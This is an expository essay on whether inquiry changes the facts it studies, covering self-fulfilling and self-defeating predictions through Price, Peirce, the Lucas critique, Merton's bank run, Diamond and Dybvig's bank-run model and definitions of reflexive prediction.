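# Whether inquiry changes the facts it studies

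## How looking for a fact could change it

Some inquiries may change or help create the facts they study. A forecast can move the market it is about, and people who know that a researcher is watching them may behave differently. Some physicists doubt whether a particle has a definite position before anyone measures it. These examples fit poorly with the usual view of inquiry as finding out what is already so, as when a surveyor measures a hill without changing its height. Philosophers, sociologists, economists and physicists have mostly studied these cases separately, under names such as self-fulfilling prophecy, the observer effect and performativity (the power of a theory, model or prediction to change the thing it describes).

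If a woman in a windowless office believes that it is raining, her belief does not affect the weather. She is wrong if the street is dry, even if everyone in the building agrees with her.

Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, borrows an example about wheat from the philosopher Roger Buck, who described it in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and therefore a sharp drop in its price. The growers hear his forecast and believe it, and so many of them turn their land over to other purposes that the oversupply never happens. The price may even rise a little. Yet the economist need not have made any mistake. If he had kept the forecast to himself, the growers would have planted as usual and the oversupply would have happened.

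### What objectivity requires

The size of the wheat harvest is as objective a fact as the rain, even though the harvest depends on people's beliefs and the rain does not. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price explained why in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives. He believes that the postman will empty the post-box at a quarter to six, so at half past five he opens his front door and walks down the road to it. His walk is as plain a fact as any, and it depends on his belief. Most facts about what people do also depend on beliefs, as does the existence of chairs, clocks, houses and streets. If "objective" meant "independent of all beliefs", hardly any of the facts about a town would be objective.

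Price therefore narrowed the claim. He thought we ordinarily assume that a fact is independent of the belief *about that very fact*. His belief about the collection time affects his walk but not the collection time itself, which depends on what other people believe, such as the post office administrators who worked out how long letters take to reach the railway station. Similarly, fifteen cars may be driving down Oxford High Street because of what their drivers believe about the quickest route, but a bystander's correct belief that cars are going by does not help cause them to be there.

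The wheat forecast breaks even this narrower rule, because belief in the glut prevents the glut. Price was more interested in beliefs that help to make themselves true. He started with Virgil's line about a crew in a boat race, that they can because they think they can. He added golfers who lost because they expected to lose, and businessmen whose shared belief in a coming slump helps to cause one. He called a belief *self-verifying* when holding it either makes its content true or makes it more probable. The weaker condition matters because a belief can improve the chance of success without guaranteeing it. A man who is sure that he can walk across a narrow plank over a river may still fall in, but he may have got more than halfway, while his companions, sure that they could not do it, did not try.

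One objection is that the same belief can come before opposite outcomes. One influenza patient firmly believes that he will recover, and does. Another believes it just as firmly, but gets up too early, does a full day's work and relapses. The belief may therefore have nothing to do with either outcome. Price answered that such a belief is only ever one cause among several, sometimes necessary but never enough by itself. The over-confident patient is harmed by a further belief, that his confidence alone will cure him. This seems right, but Price did not dwell on the consequence that, if other causes are always at work, no single recovery or crossing can establish that the belief helped. Establishing that would require comparing people who hold the belief with similar people who do not, and Price offered only everyday examples.

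Price explained why nothing magical happens when a belief helps bring about what is believed. Believing is a state of a person and has effects, but the content of the belief, that Timothy will get across the plank, has none. Someone convinced that he cannot cross does not try, or tries while frightened and ashamed, which spoils his balance. Someone who thinks he can cross is free to try and more likely to stay calm. The belief can also be someone else's. Price imagined a headmaster who thinks a boy can win a university scholarship. The boy does not believe it, but he lets the headmaster talk him into sitting the examination and, to his great surprise, wins.

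Price put two limits on self-verifying beliefs. They never concern the past, which nobody can alter, and they always concern conscious beings. The second limit seems too strict. A rumour that flour is about to run out can send shoppers to clear the shelves, and the belief that comes true is about flour. A safer claim is that a belief can make itself true only through someone who can act on it, though it may be about anything that such action can affect. Harel similarly holds that only agents can react to a prediction, though he allows that in principle an agent need not be human. Cloud seeding aside, nobody acting on the belief of the woman in the office could change whether it rains.

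### Measuring, expecting, classifying

Belief in a prediction is only one way inquiry can change what it studies. Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024), in *Reactivity in the human sciences*, find that science and the people it studies affect each other both while researchers are gathering data and afterwards, when people act on a result. The result may be a prediction, a model or a category that scientists sort people into. This gives three ways inquiry can change a fact, grouped by what the inquirer is doing.

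Measuring something can change it before there is any result. For example, a woman in an interview might say what she thinks the researcher would like to hear. An *observer effect* is a change that observing or measuring produces in the thing studied. It can also occur in things without minds, as when a cold thermometer cools a small cup of tea, whatever temperature anyone expected to read.

Expecting an outcome can change it when people respond to the content of a prediction. The growers had to hear that a glut was coming, believe it and act on it. If the economist had measured their fields in secret and told nobody, the growers would have had nothing to react to.

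Classifying people can change how they behave, even if nobody has made a forecast, because it gives them a description of themselves. Someone who receives a diagnosis may start to behave as he thinks such patients behave, or may resist the label. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term *looping effects* for cases where people change in response to being classified, so that the classification must change in turn.

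These routes often run together, and Marchionni and colleagues grant that the differences between reactions to scientific results are not clear-cut. For example, a school test measures a pupil, her mark puts her in the top or bottom set, and her teachers then expect more or less of her. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because a precaution against one may not work against another. A hidden camera can stop people from reacting to being watched, but not from reacting to a forecast in the newspaper. Not every response to a researcher is a problem, either. Marchionni and colleagues count a reaction only if it could call the science's findings into question, which rules out a volunteer pressing a button when the experimenter asks her to.

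### Causing a fact and being part of it

The growers' belief in a glut is separate from the harvest and affects it through decisions about land. This is *causal dependence*, in which a belief sets off events, usually actions, that bring the fact about. Some facts are tied to belief more closely. A banknote is money partly because people continue to treat it as money. This is *constitutive dependence*, in which people's beliefs are part of what the fact consists in, rather than an earlier cause of it.

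The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) uses a watch and a cocktail party to distinguish the two relations. Watches exist because people had the idea of a watch and built some. It is possible, though extremely unlikely, that an object with all the inner workings of a watch had always lain on a heath. The idea is normally needed to cause a watch, but only to cause it. The cocktail party example comes from the philosopher John Searle. In his view, a roomful of people with drinks is not a cocktail party unless they take it to be one, and no accident of nature could produce the party without that attitude.

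A rough test is to imagine the belief gone. If the growers forget by August why they planted barley, the barley is still in the field. If everyone stopped accepting a currency overnight, the tills would hold printed paper the next morning but no money. There are facts of both sorts about Price's post-box. The administrators' beliefs about trains caused the collection to be at a quarter to six. But part of what makes a letter dropped through the slot count as *posted* is the standing that people give to the box and the post office.

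The test also shows that constitutive dependence seldom gives any one person much power over a fact. A shopper who privately decides that banknotes are worthless still has money in her purse, because its status as money depends on the attitude people share. Her belief about the notes can therefore be false. So although money depends on belief, it meets Price's standard of objectivity for any single believer, but not for all believers together.

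### The fact and the record of it

Sometimes a prediction seems to have changed a fact when it has changed only what somebody wrote down. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe a teacher who hears that a certain pupil will do well. She might set the pupil harder exercises, and the pupil learns a good deal from them and gets a high mark. Or she might teach the same lessons but read the pupil's examination more kindly because she expects it to be good. The mark is high again, but the pupil has learned no more than she would have without the prediction.

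Someone who looked only at the marks could not tell these two cases apart. How much lenient marking can help fulfil the prediction depends on what the teacher has heard. If the prediction is that the pupil will "succeed", and the teacher decides what counts as success, lenient marking can make it true. If the prediction is that she will answer at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly, lenient marking can make little difference, though giving her harder exercises could still help her reach that score.

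King and Mertens find the same ambiguity in predictive policing, the use of computer systems to forecast where and when crime will be high. When a police captain sends extra patrols to an area the system has marked, the officers there see and record more crime than they otherwise would, so the recorded figures match the forecast. But the amount of crime in the area may not have changed. In that case, the prediction has changed only the number of recorded crimes, which is poor evidence of how much crime there is, the fact residents care about. Many alleged self-fulfilling predictions need to be checked for this problem before they count as cases of belief changing the world, using a measure that the people who hold the expectation do not control.

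### Degrees of belief and predictions that move their target

This report has so far treated belief as all or nothing, but people are more sure of some things than others. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks rain is a little over twice as likely as no rain.

The cases differ in whether, and in which direction, the chance of an event changes with people's credence in it. To use invented numbers, the chance of rain this afternoon might be 0.3 whatever anyone believes. The chance that a man gets across the plank might be 0.9 if he is nearly certain he will and 0.4 if he is full of doubt, so it rises with his credence. The chance of a wheat glut might be 0.8 if the growers give the forecast no credence and 0.1 if they are convinced by it, so it falls as their credence rises.

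A *self-fulfilling prediction* becomes true, or more likely, because people believe it or act on it. A *self-defeating prediction* becomes false, or less likely, for the same reason. Marchionni and colleagues give the example of an epidemic that people contain because they hear it is coming and keep their distance from one another. Some writers define the terms more strictly. For the sociologist Robert Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy has to begin as a false account of the situation, such as a false rumour of insolvency that ruins a bank. The broader definition also includes predictions that only change how likely an outcome is, as Price's did.

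Harel uses an example to show why the definition has to keep belief and action. A scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a group of journals over some period, and his figure is one more than would otherwise appear. He then publishes the prediction in one of those journals, which brings the total up to his number. Publishing the prediction made it true, but nobody believed it or acted on it. Definitions that require only that the way a prediction spread affected its truth would cover both this case and the wheat forecast, although the two have little in common.

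It is harder to settle how anyone could tell that a prediction had defeated itself. Buck compared what happened with what would have happened had the forecast stayed private. Harel objects that no one can observe what would have happened, so he compares two periods instead. The economist's theory gave a correct forecast in an earlier season and a false one in a later season, when the growers believed it. Their belief explains why they switched crops, and the switch was enough to make the forecast false. The earlier season is useful evidence, because if the theory had always failed, there would be little reason to attribute its latest failure to the growers. But a drought could also have prevented the glut. Ruling that out still requires an estimate of how much wheat the growers would have harvested had they not switched, which is itself a judgement about what would have happened.

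### Four views

How much of the world depends on inquiry in any of these ways is a further matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local claims, that people's social activity makes certain particular facts, from the global claim that it makes every fact, and a similar division runs through the wider debate about inquiry. Four views cover most of the ground:

- Inquiry finds facts that are already fixed, and where it disturbs something, the disturbance is one more fact to be found.
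- Expectations cause some facts, because people act on what they expect.
- Descriptions make some facts, because certain kinds of people and institutions are what they are partly through how people describe them.
- Observers share in making all facts, those of physics included, so that no fact is wholly independent of them.

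## The view that inquiry finds facts already fixed

Realists about inquiry hold that things are a certain way and that a good investigator finds out which way. They can accept that a harvest may shrink because people believe a forecast. They add that the effect of a belief is also something to find out about, so such cases don't refute the ordinary view of inquiry.

### What Peirce meant by the real

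In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined a real thing as one whose features do not depend on what anyone thinks they are. A fictional thing, by contrast, has whatever features somebody imagines it to have. Peirce allowed that real things can depend on minds, and used dreams as an example. Suppose a woman dreamt of a flood last night but is convinced at breakfast that she dreamt of a fire. She is wrong, because although the dream depended on her thinking, it does not depend on what she or anyone else now thinks she dreamt.

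The wheat harvest passes the same test, because once the grain is in, an official who believes it was a record crop is mistaken.

Peirce thought the definition still left unclear how to tell a true belief from a false one. He answered that investigators converge. One astronomer works out the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and physicists measure it in other ways. Their results differ at first, then draw together as each improves his method. Peirce called an opinion true if everyone who investigates is bound to agree on it in the end, and he called the thing it describes real.

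He noticed that this seems to make reality depend on opinion. He replied that reality does not depend on what any finite number of people think. All humans might accept a falsehood until they died out, but another species that later pursued the question far enough would still reach the true answer.

The speed of light stays the same while physicists improve their methods, but an economist who publishes each new estimate of the coming wheat harvest may change the size of the harvest each time. Nothing in Peirce's account guarantees that these estimates will converge. After the harvest, people can check the records and agree on its size. Peirce's account therefore fits past facts more easily than future ones.

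### The argument from time

Writers in the rationalist community, which is centred on the web forum LessWrong, often quote a passage by the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin that begins, "What is true is already so. Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." Gendlin adds that people can stand the truth because they are already enduring it. The passage appears as prose on page 140 of the second edition of his book *Focusing*, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Litany of Gendlin* (2011). Rationalists set it out as verse and call it *The Litany of Gendlin*.

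The lines apply to a man who has found a lump in his neck and keeps putting off seeing a doctor because it feels as though the diagnosis would make him ill. If he has a tumour, he had it before he saw the doctor. An effect cannot come before its cause, so the diagnosis cannot have caused the tumour.

A patient who learns that he has a tumour may sleep badly and frighten his family, but knowing about the tumour does not make it worse. The harm comes from believing that he has a tumour, and he would suffer it just as much if the diagnosis were mistaken.

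The argument also covers some predictions. Harel cites the economist Milton Friedman's point that a scientist can predict something that has already happened if she does not know of any observation of it. When a geologist predicts that a drill will strike oil, the oil is already there or it is not.

This view is harder to defend for facts about the present. In his Gifford Archives lecture, Price held that beliefs about the present can also make themselves true. A man who can cross a plank because he thinks he can has that ability now, even if he crosses later. Price also said that some people can make their left forefinger tingle by thinking attentively, for half a minute or so, that it is tingling. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her finger is tingling, and her attention makes it start to tingle before she is sure of her answer. She has not changed how the finger felt when she began,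 so the argument from time still holds, but only for the finger's state before her inquiry affected it. The argument also assumes that there was a definite state to find, which some physicists deny for particles.

### Belief as one more cause

Realists have a stronger argument for what happens afterwards. If a belief affects an outcome, its effect is one more causal fact, and a complete theory would include it. Price thought that whether a belief helps make itself true was an empirical question, like any other question about what mental states cause. On this view, the economist's theory of wheat left out one cause of the harvest, the growers' response to his forecast, and he can improve the theory by adding it.

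In the last section's invented figures, the chance of a glut fell from 0.8 to 0.1 as the growers came to believe the forecast. That chance depends on what they believe, but the two figures are the same whichever forecast the economist issues. They describe how the growers would respond to a forecast, and he can investigate that response as he would anything else. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that, under certain conditions, there is at least one public forecast that will come true even after people react to it.

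Price suggested looking for the steps between a belief and the event that makes it true, such as making an effort and staying calm on the plank. A thought that made itself true without such steps would be a real puzzle. A harder case than the plank is a writer who cannot finish a sentence, tells himself at bedtime that the words will come at half past nine the next morning, and usually finds that they do. Price thought a night's rest explained only part of this, and supposed that unconscious thinking explained the remainder. He was satisfied if he could suggest a plausible step, which is a low standard because one can nearly always be suggested. The realist would have better support from a science that had gone wrong by ignoring people's expectations, if its practitioners could specify exactly how to include them.

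### Inflation and unemployment

Macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, provides such a case. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that wages in Britain had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for the United States in 1960. They estimated that prices would be stable at about 5.5 percent unemployment, and that reducing unemployment to 3 percent would bring inflation of 4 to 5 percent a year. According to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation*, policymakers of the 1960s and 1970s generally believed that modestly higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment. Samuelson and Solow had warned that the curve could shift, but according to the Cato Institute, people largely ignored the warning. US inflation rose from 1.2 percent in 1962 to 5.8 percent in 1970. During the 1970s inflation and unemployment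 rose together.

Robert Lucas explained how such a curve could fail in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). His argument, now called the Lucas critique, starts from sellers who see the price in their own market but not the general level of prices. Take a baker who finds that bread is fetching more than she expected. Perhaps people want more bread, which is a reason to bake more. Or perhaps all prices are going up, including those she pays, which is no reason to. She cannot tell, so she assumes a bit of both and bakes slightly more. When inflation is higher than people expected, sellers everywhere make the same mistake and total output rises. In a simple version of Lucas's model:

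output = normal output + *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Here *k* measures how strongly sellers respond to a surprise. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for years, so everyone expects 2 percent. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above normal, and in a year with 1 percent inflation, it is half a percent below. An economist who plots many such years will find a steady line on which each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half point of output, and therefore more jobs.

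The government sees the line and decides to keep inflation at 4 percent. In the first year output rises by 1 percent, which matches the line. Then sellers come to expect 4 percent, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to normal. To get the extra 1 percent back, the government would need inflation of 6 percent, and that would work only until people expected 6 percent.

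The slope of the line can change too. In Lucas's model, *k* depends on how much of a surprising price rise sellers attribute to their own market. That share is τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, sellers attribute half of the rise to their own market. If erratic policy makes σ² three times as large as τ², they attribute only a quarter of it to their own market, and the same surprise produces half as much extra output.

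Economists had tested whether permanent inflation lowers unemployment by running simulations on large statistical models, most of which implied that it does. Lucas replied that these tests were irrelevant, because a model fitted to years under one policy can show a lasting trade-off even if a permanent change in inflation would have no lasting effect on unemployment. The model's success at forecasting the next few months doesn't make the tests valid, because people's expectations may change little in that time.

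The same problem arises with taxes. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had treated a tax credit as permanent when they estimated its effect on business investment. Lucas considered a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one. Firms that know this have a strong reason to buy machines while the credit is on. He calculated that switching it on would raise investment by about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied, though he expected a smaller ratio if firms took longer to adjust. The credit is the same size in both cases, and only firms' expectations about its future differ.

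In *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (1980), Thomas Sargent illustrated the general point with an American football team that nearly always kicks the ball away on its fourth attempt to advance, because it gets only four. Someone who knew only the team's record could safely predict another kick next week. But if the league allowed six attempts, the record would be a poor guide, and anyone who understood the game would see that the team no longer had the same reason to kick on its fourth.

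Lucas's remedy was to treat a policy as a rule and estimate how people's behaviour varies with the rule. This can work if people understand the rule. He thought nobody could predict how people would respond to a string of unannounced decisions with no pattern. A government that wants to forecast what citizens will do therefore has to tell them what rule it is following. Sargent reported that most research along these lines assumed *rational expectations*, which means people understand how the taxes and prices they face change over time.

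All this fits the realist view well. The relation between inflation and output held only while expectations stayed the same, but an economist can look for facts that explain both why it held and why it stopped. One is how willing sellers are to work more now and less later, which Lucas expected to be fairly stable over time and between economies at a similar level of development. If that also varied with policy, economists would have to look for more basic facts, and Lucas gave no proof that they would ever find any that don't vary.

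Levin and Taylor (2009), in *Falling Behind the Curve*, used surveys and financial market data to show that Americans' long-run inflation expectations rose markedly from 1965 to 1969, levelled off in the mid-1970s and climbed again from 1977 to 1980. That fits the idea that expectations shifted the curve. But Gordon (2018) rejects the assumption that unemployment changes only when inflation fools workers or firms. He attributes much more to the slow adjustment of wages and prices, and keeps a downward-sloping Phillips curve in his explanation of the 1970s. Oil prices also jumped in that decade, so the 1970s do not establish how much of the change was due to expectations. Lucas's logical point still holds, because a pattern that depends on what people expect is a bad guide to a policy that would change those expectations.

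### Whether only people react

Adolf Grünbaum disagreed with philosophers who thought that reactions like these separate the human sciences from the natural ones. Harel quotes his example from 1956. A computer predicts that a missile will miss its target on its present course. The computer then sends the missile new instructions, the missile turns, and the prediction comes out false. Grünbaum asked how this differed in principle from the wheat forecast, when everything the missile does follows from the laws of physics.

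Roger Buck answered in 1963 that the missile obeys orders, whereas the growers act on a belief. Grünbaum replied that he had been arguing against Merton's account of self-defeating predictions, not Buck's. Buck concluded that he and Grünbaum were engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other". Harel agrees, because Buck's definition required people to be involved, which settled the matter in advance.

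Harel separates two questions that the exchange ran together. One is whether only the human sciences make predictions that people's reactions can make false. Other sciences make them too. Some decades ago, zoologists thought the snow leopard would probably soon be extinct. Governments and other organisations set out to protect it, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that it was no longer endangered. Harel calls this a clear case of a prediction made false by the reaction to it, though a change in an official category may also reflect better counting.

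For Harel, the reaction can come from any agent, human or not, meaning anything that acts on its beliefs to reach its goals. He thinks humans are the only agents we know of, but allows that animals, aliens, robots and advanced AI systems could also be agents. Price was more willing to include animals. He suggested that his cat might be able to jump to the top of a cupboard only because it believed it could.

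Realists can accept either side's definition. Buck was right that the missile has no beliefs, at least in any ordinary sense. But Grünbaum's example shows that a prediction can cause its own failure in a wholly physical system. If beliefs are causes too, the growers' case needs a longer explanation than the missile's, but it doesn't require a different idea of what a fact is.

### Facts about the future

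The hardest cases for the realist are facts about the future that depend on what people believe now. Suppose Timothy is standing at one end of a plank, wondering whether he will get across. Gendlin's lines do not help him, because whether he gets across may depend partly on what he comes to believe.

A realist can reply by judging predictions only after the event. Harel does this to avoid the philosophical dispute over whether a statement about tomorrow is already true or false today. By this evening Timothy will have crossed or fallen in, and nobody's opinion will be able to change which. This is true, but it doesn't help Timothy, who has to decide what to expect before he sets off.

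A better reply is that some facts about his prospects are already fixed. In the earlier example, his chance of getting across was 0.9 if he was nearly certain he would, and 0.4 if he was full of doubt. Both chances hold before he steps onto the plank, and he could estimate them from how similar people have done.

Peirce could not have given this reply in 1878. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* he imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything else touches it. He held that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is not a question of fact, so whether the diamond was hard all along is a question about how we choose to arrange our words. He later gave up this view. A realist who relies on what would happen both if Timothy were confident and if he were not has to reject it too.

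Some reactions are also impossible to foresee. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears the prediction and invents a way to stop it. Harel argues that no one could have predicted this from what was known beforehand, because the invention was creative. A realist can still say there was a fact about how people would respond to the announcement. But then no inquiry at the time could have discovered that fact, and it is harder to see what the physicist's theory should have included.

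Timothy's case does not need anything so unpredictable. He might know both figures exactly, and knowing them would change neither. He would still have to work out how confident to be, and his chance of getting across depends on the answer.

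## The view that expectations bring some facts about

Timothy's chance of crossing the plank depends on his own confidence. Other outcomes depend on what many people expect of one another, and usually no one person can change them by changing her own expectations. For example, to explain why a bank failed, an investigator has to know what its customers believed as well as how much cash it held.

### Thomas, Merton and Popper

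In 1928 the sociologists William Isaac Thomas and Dorothy Swaine Thomas wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem. It means that people act on what they believe about a situation, so a mistaken belief can have real effects. If villagers think a house is haunted, they avoid it after dark and it sells cheaply, but this does not make the house haunted.

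Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, discussed the narrower case in which a belief causes the very thing believed. He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent, meaning that it owes more than it owns. Some of them queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent.

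Merton's other examples of self-fulfilling prophecies include a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying, and two countries that arm against each other because both think war is inevitable. Merton thought such prophecies help mistakes persist, because whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that he was right.

The philosopher Karl Popper had a broader idea, which he called the *Oedipus effect*. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, quotes his 1957 definition: the influence of a prediction on the predicted event or, more generally, of information on the situation it is about. This covers both the wheat forecast and the bank, because the influence can make a prediction false as well as true. People can even fulfil a prediction by trying to prevent it, as Oedipus does in the Greek story. An oracle foretells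 that he will kill his father, and while trying to escape this fate he kills a stranger who is his father.

Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Popper at first thought the Oedipus effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones. He later changed his mind because he saw that in biology too, even in molecular biology, expectations often help to bring about what is expected (quoted on the site Quotewise). Popper uses "expectation" loosely here, since molecules have no beliefs, and his later view is close to Grünbaum's view of the missile.

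### From belief to outcome

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps. Someone believes something, acts on that belief, and so makes it true. The process can stop at any step. A depositor may hear the rumour and not believe it, believe it but be unable to get to the bank, or withdraw her savings from a bank with so much cash that the withdrawal makes no difference. Biggs notes that people often act on mistaken beliefs, but their actions rarely make those beliefs true.

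One reason people act on a rumour without checking it, according to Biggs, is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A depositor who withdraws from a sound bank wastes an hour, but if she stays with a failing one she could lose everything, and that danger grows the longer she waits for better evidence. So she may sensibly join the queue even if she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the rumour is true.

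The action also has to produce the expected result. Sometimes this happens because the person the belief is about accepts it, as when a pupil hears that he is poor at mathematics and stops practising. But he may reject his teacher's opinion and still learn less because she gives him easier work. Similarly, if police attack a crowd because they expect violence, the crowd may fight back without thinking of itself as violent.

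### A bank with a hundred depositors

The same facts about a bank can support opposite expectations. Suppose, leaving interest aside, that 100 people have each deposited $100 in a bank. The bank has $3,000 in cash and $7,000 in loans, which borrowers will repay in full if the bank waits. If it needs the money early, it gets only 60 cents for each dollar of loans.

The bank can pay up to 30 people from its cash without touching its loans. If 40 people withdraw, it needs another $1,000, and to raise it must give up about $1,667 of loans. That leaves $5,333 for the 60 people who waited, or about $89 each. The more people withdraw, the less is left for each of the others:

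| People who withdraw early | What each person who waits gets |
|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | $100 |
| 40 | about $89 |
| 50 | about $73 |
| 60 | $50 |
| 72 or more | nothing |

Suppose 20 people need their money this week and the other 80 would rather leave theirs in the bank if it is safe. If everyone expects only those 20 to withdraw, the others have no reason to queue, so only 20 withdraw and the expectation proves true. If everyone expects everyone else to withdraw, anyone who waits can expect to get nothing, while anyone who queues has a 72 percent chance of getting her $100, so everyone queues and that expectation proves true too.

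Some predictions would turn out false if everyone believed them. For example, if everyone believed that exactly 50 people would withdraw, each would see that she could get $100 by queuing and only about $73 by waiting, so all 100 people would queue.

The example also makes the realist's task harder. Even if he knows how much cash the bank has and how its depositors would respond to any forecast, he cannot predict whether it will fail without knowing what they expect. Announcing his prediction might also change their expectations.

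### Why banks are open to runs

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 1983) built a general model with the same two outcomes and explained why banks put themselves at risk. People do not know when they will need their money, and a bank can insure them against needing it early.

In *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) gives an example in which 100 people each have $1 to invest. Each dollar invested returns $2 after two periods but only $1 after one. A quarter of the people will need their money after one period, though nobody knows in advance who. A bank collects the $100 and offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one period and about $1.81 to anyone who waits for the second. If only 25 people withdraw early, they take $32, and the remaining $68 doubles to $136, enough to pay the other 75 about $1.81 each. On average, people get slightly less than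 if they had invested alone, but a cautious person accepts that in return for an extra 28 cents if she needs her money early.

The bank could not pay everyone $1.28 early, because it has only $100. If *f* is the fraction of people who withdraw early, then until the money runs out each person who waits gets

2 × (1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*)

This falls below $1.28 once *f* passes 0.5625, so anyone who expects more than about 56 percent of depositors to withdraw should withdraw too. In the simpler bank the tipping point was 30 percent, because people who waited earned no interest to offset a loss. Diamond and Dybvig show that their bank could rule out runs by paying only $1 to people who withdraw early, but it would then offer depositors nothing they could not get on their own.

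In their model, a run starts with a shift in expectations, which could depend on almost anything. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. Many depositors may know that the story is inaccurate and still run, because they think others will act on it. In Merton's example, then, the men in Millingville's lobby could have joined the run without believing the rumour, as long as they thought other people believed it.

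A bank can stop a run by limiting withdrawals. If the simple bank announces that it will pay only the first 30 people early, the other 70 can count on $100 each when the borrowers repay, so they have no reason to hurry. But if 40 people need their money that week, ten of them cannot get it. Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can work better than a limit when nobody knows how many people will need cash. If depositors trust the guarantee, they do not run, and in the model the government never has to rescue the bank.

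### Whether the belief must be false at first

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first. The rumour in his example meets this condition, because the bank was not insolvent on Wednesday morning, but the prediction that everyone will run was never false if it came true. Before anyone has decided what to do, the state of the simple bank leaves both outcomes open, so neither "few will run" nor "all will run" is yet true or false. Some philosophers would say that statements about the future are true or false in advance, but in that case, if everyone does run, "all will run" was true from the start.

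The condition also excludes ordinary days, when depositors' confidence keeps a bank open just as a panic can close it. Merton himself said that the bank's stability depended on its depositors' belief in it, yet his definition counts only the panic.

Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different one would have produced a different outcome. To decide whether the police fulfilled their own prediction, we need to know only whether the crowd would have gone home quietly if the police had held back, not whether it was peaceful by nature.

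Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must wrongly think that the belief merely reflected the facts. This excludes driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know that they keep left because they expect others to. The condition seems too strict for bank runs. The depositors in Diamond and Dybvig's model understand why their bank fails, so Biggs's definition would exclude their run, although it destroys the bank in the same way as a run by depositors who misunderstand the cause.

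### Four definitions of a reflexive prediction

Philosophers of science have used the term *reflexive prediction* for predictions that affect their own truth, whether they fulfil or defeat themselves. Harel compares three earlier definitions and offers a replacement:

- Roger Buck (1963) required that the prediction would have differed in truth if it had been more or less public. Its publicity had to be necessary for people to form the beliefs that affected the outcome, and they had to believe the prediction and act on it. Something about its publicity or its effects also had to be abnormal or unexpected.
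- Romanos (1973) required only that the way people worded and spread the prediction helped cause it to come true or false.
- Kopec (2011) dropped the wording and kept the spreading. He also counted predictions whose spread only changes the probability of the event.
- Harel (2026) requires a scientific theory whose predictions go from right to wrong between two periods, or the reverse, because people believed the later prediction and acted on it.

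Harel describes a scholar whose prediction of how many papers would appear came true only because the article containing it was one of them. Romanos and Kopec would call the prediction reflexive because publishing it made it true, but Buck and Harel would not, because nobody believed it and acted on that belief.

Buck and Harel seem right to treat this case differently from a bank run. The depositors responded to the rumour's content, whereas an article on any other subject would have raised the total too. But Kopec's allowance for changes in probability, like Price's, is also worth keeping, and Harel says his own definition could take a similar form. Harel's definition would still exclude Millingville's bank, because nobody derived the rumour from a scientific theory.

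Lowe objects that a prediction can change behaviour a great deal without coming true. Suppose a theory predicts that people will contribute nothing to a shared fund. Those who hear the prediction give 20 percent of their money on average, while the others give about 50 percent. The prediction is false for both groups, and the chance that everyone gives exactly nothing has hardly changed, so the effect is very weak even by Kopec's definition. When a prediction is a number, it makes more sense to ask how much closer the result moved to that number.

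### Expectations that were simply accurate

The main objection to this view is that many expectations come true because they were accurate. A teacher may expect a pupil to do well because the pupil is able, and depositors may run because their bank really is insolvent. Biggs points out that these cases look just like self-fulfilling ones to the people involved, since in both a belief comes first and the expected event follows. The difference is that in a self-fulfilling case, a different belief would have led to a different outcome, all else being equal.

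Experiments can directly test whether expectations bring facts about. Researchers choose some pupils at random, tell their teacher that these pupils are especially promising, and later compare them with the rest of the class. Because the choice was random, the teacher's new expectation can't reflect ability she had noticed. In another experiment that Biggs describes, a music website let people listen to songs and see how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, the researchers reversed the ranking, so the most popular songs appeared least popular. The worst songs then gained listeners and the best lost them, so beliefs about a song's popularity had their own effect on how many people listened to it. But over time the very best songs rose again, which suggests that quality mattered too.

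When researchers cannot run experiments, they can look for cases in which the belief was certainly unfounded. Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50 percent return in 45 days from trading postal coupons between countries, and never tried to do the trading. In January 1920 his agent recruited 17 people, who invested an average of about $100. Ponzi paid them with money from later investors, and the amount coming in roughly quadrupled every month. In July about 20,000 people invested. Ponzi had no business that could have earned the early investors' returns, so the returns existed only because other people believed in them. Weeks later a newspaper found that Ponzi had once been arrested for fraud, and the scheme collapsed.

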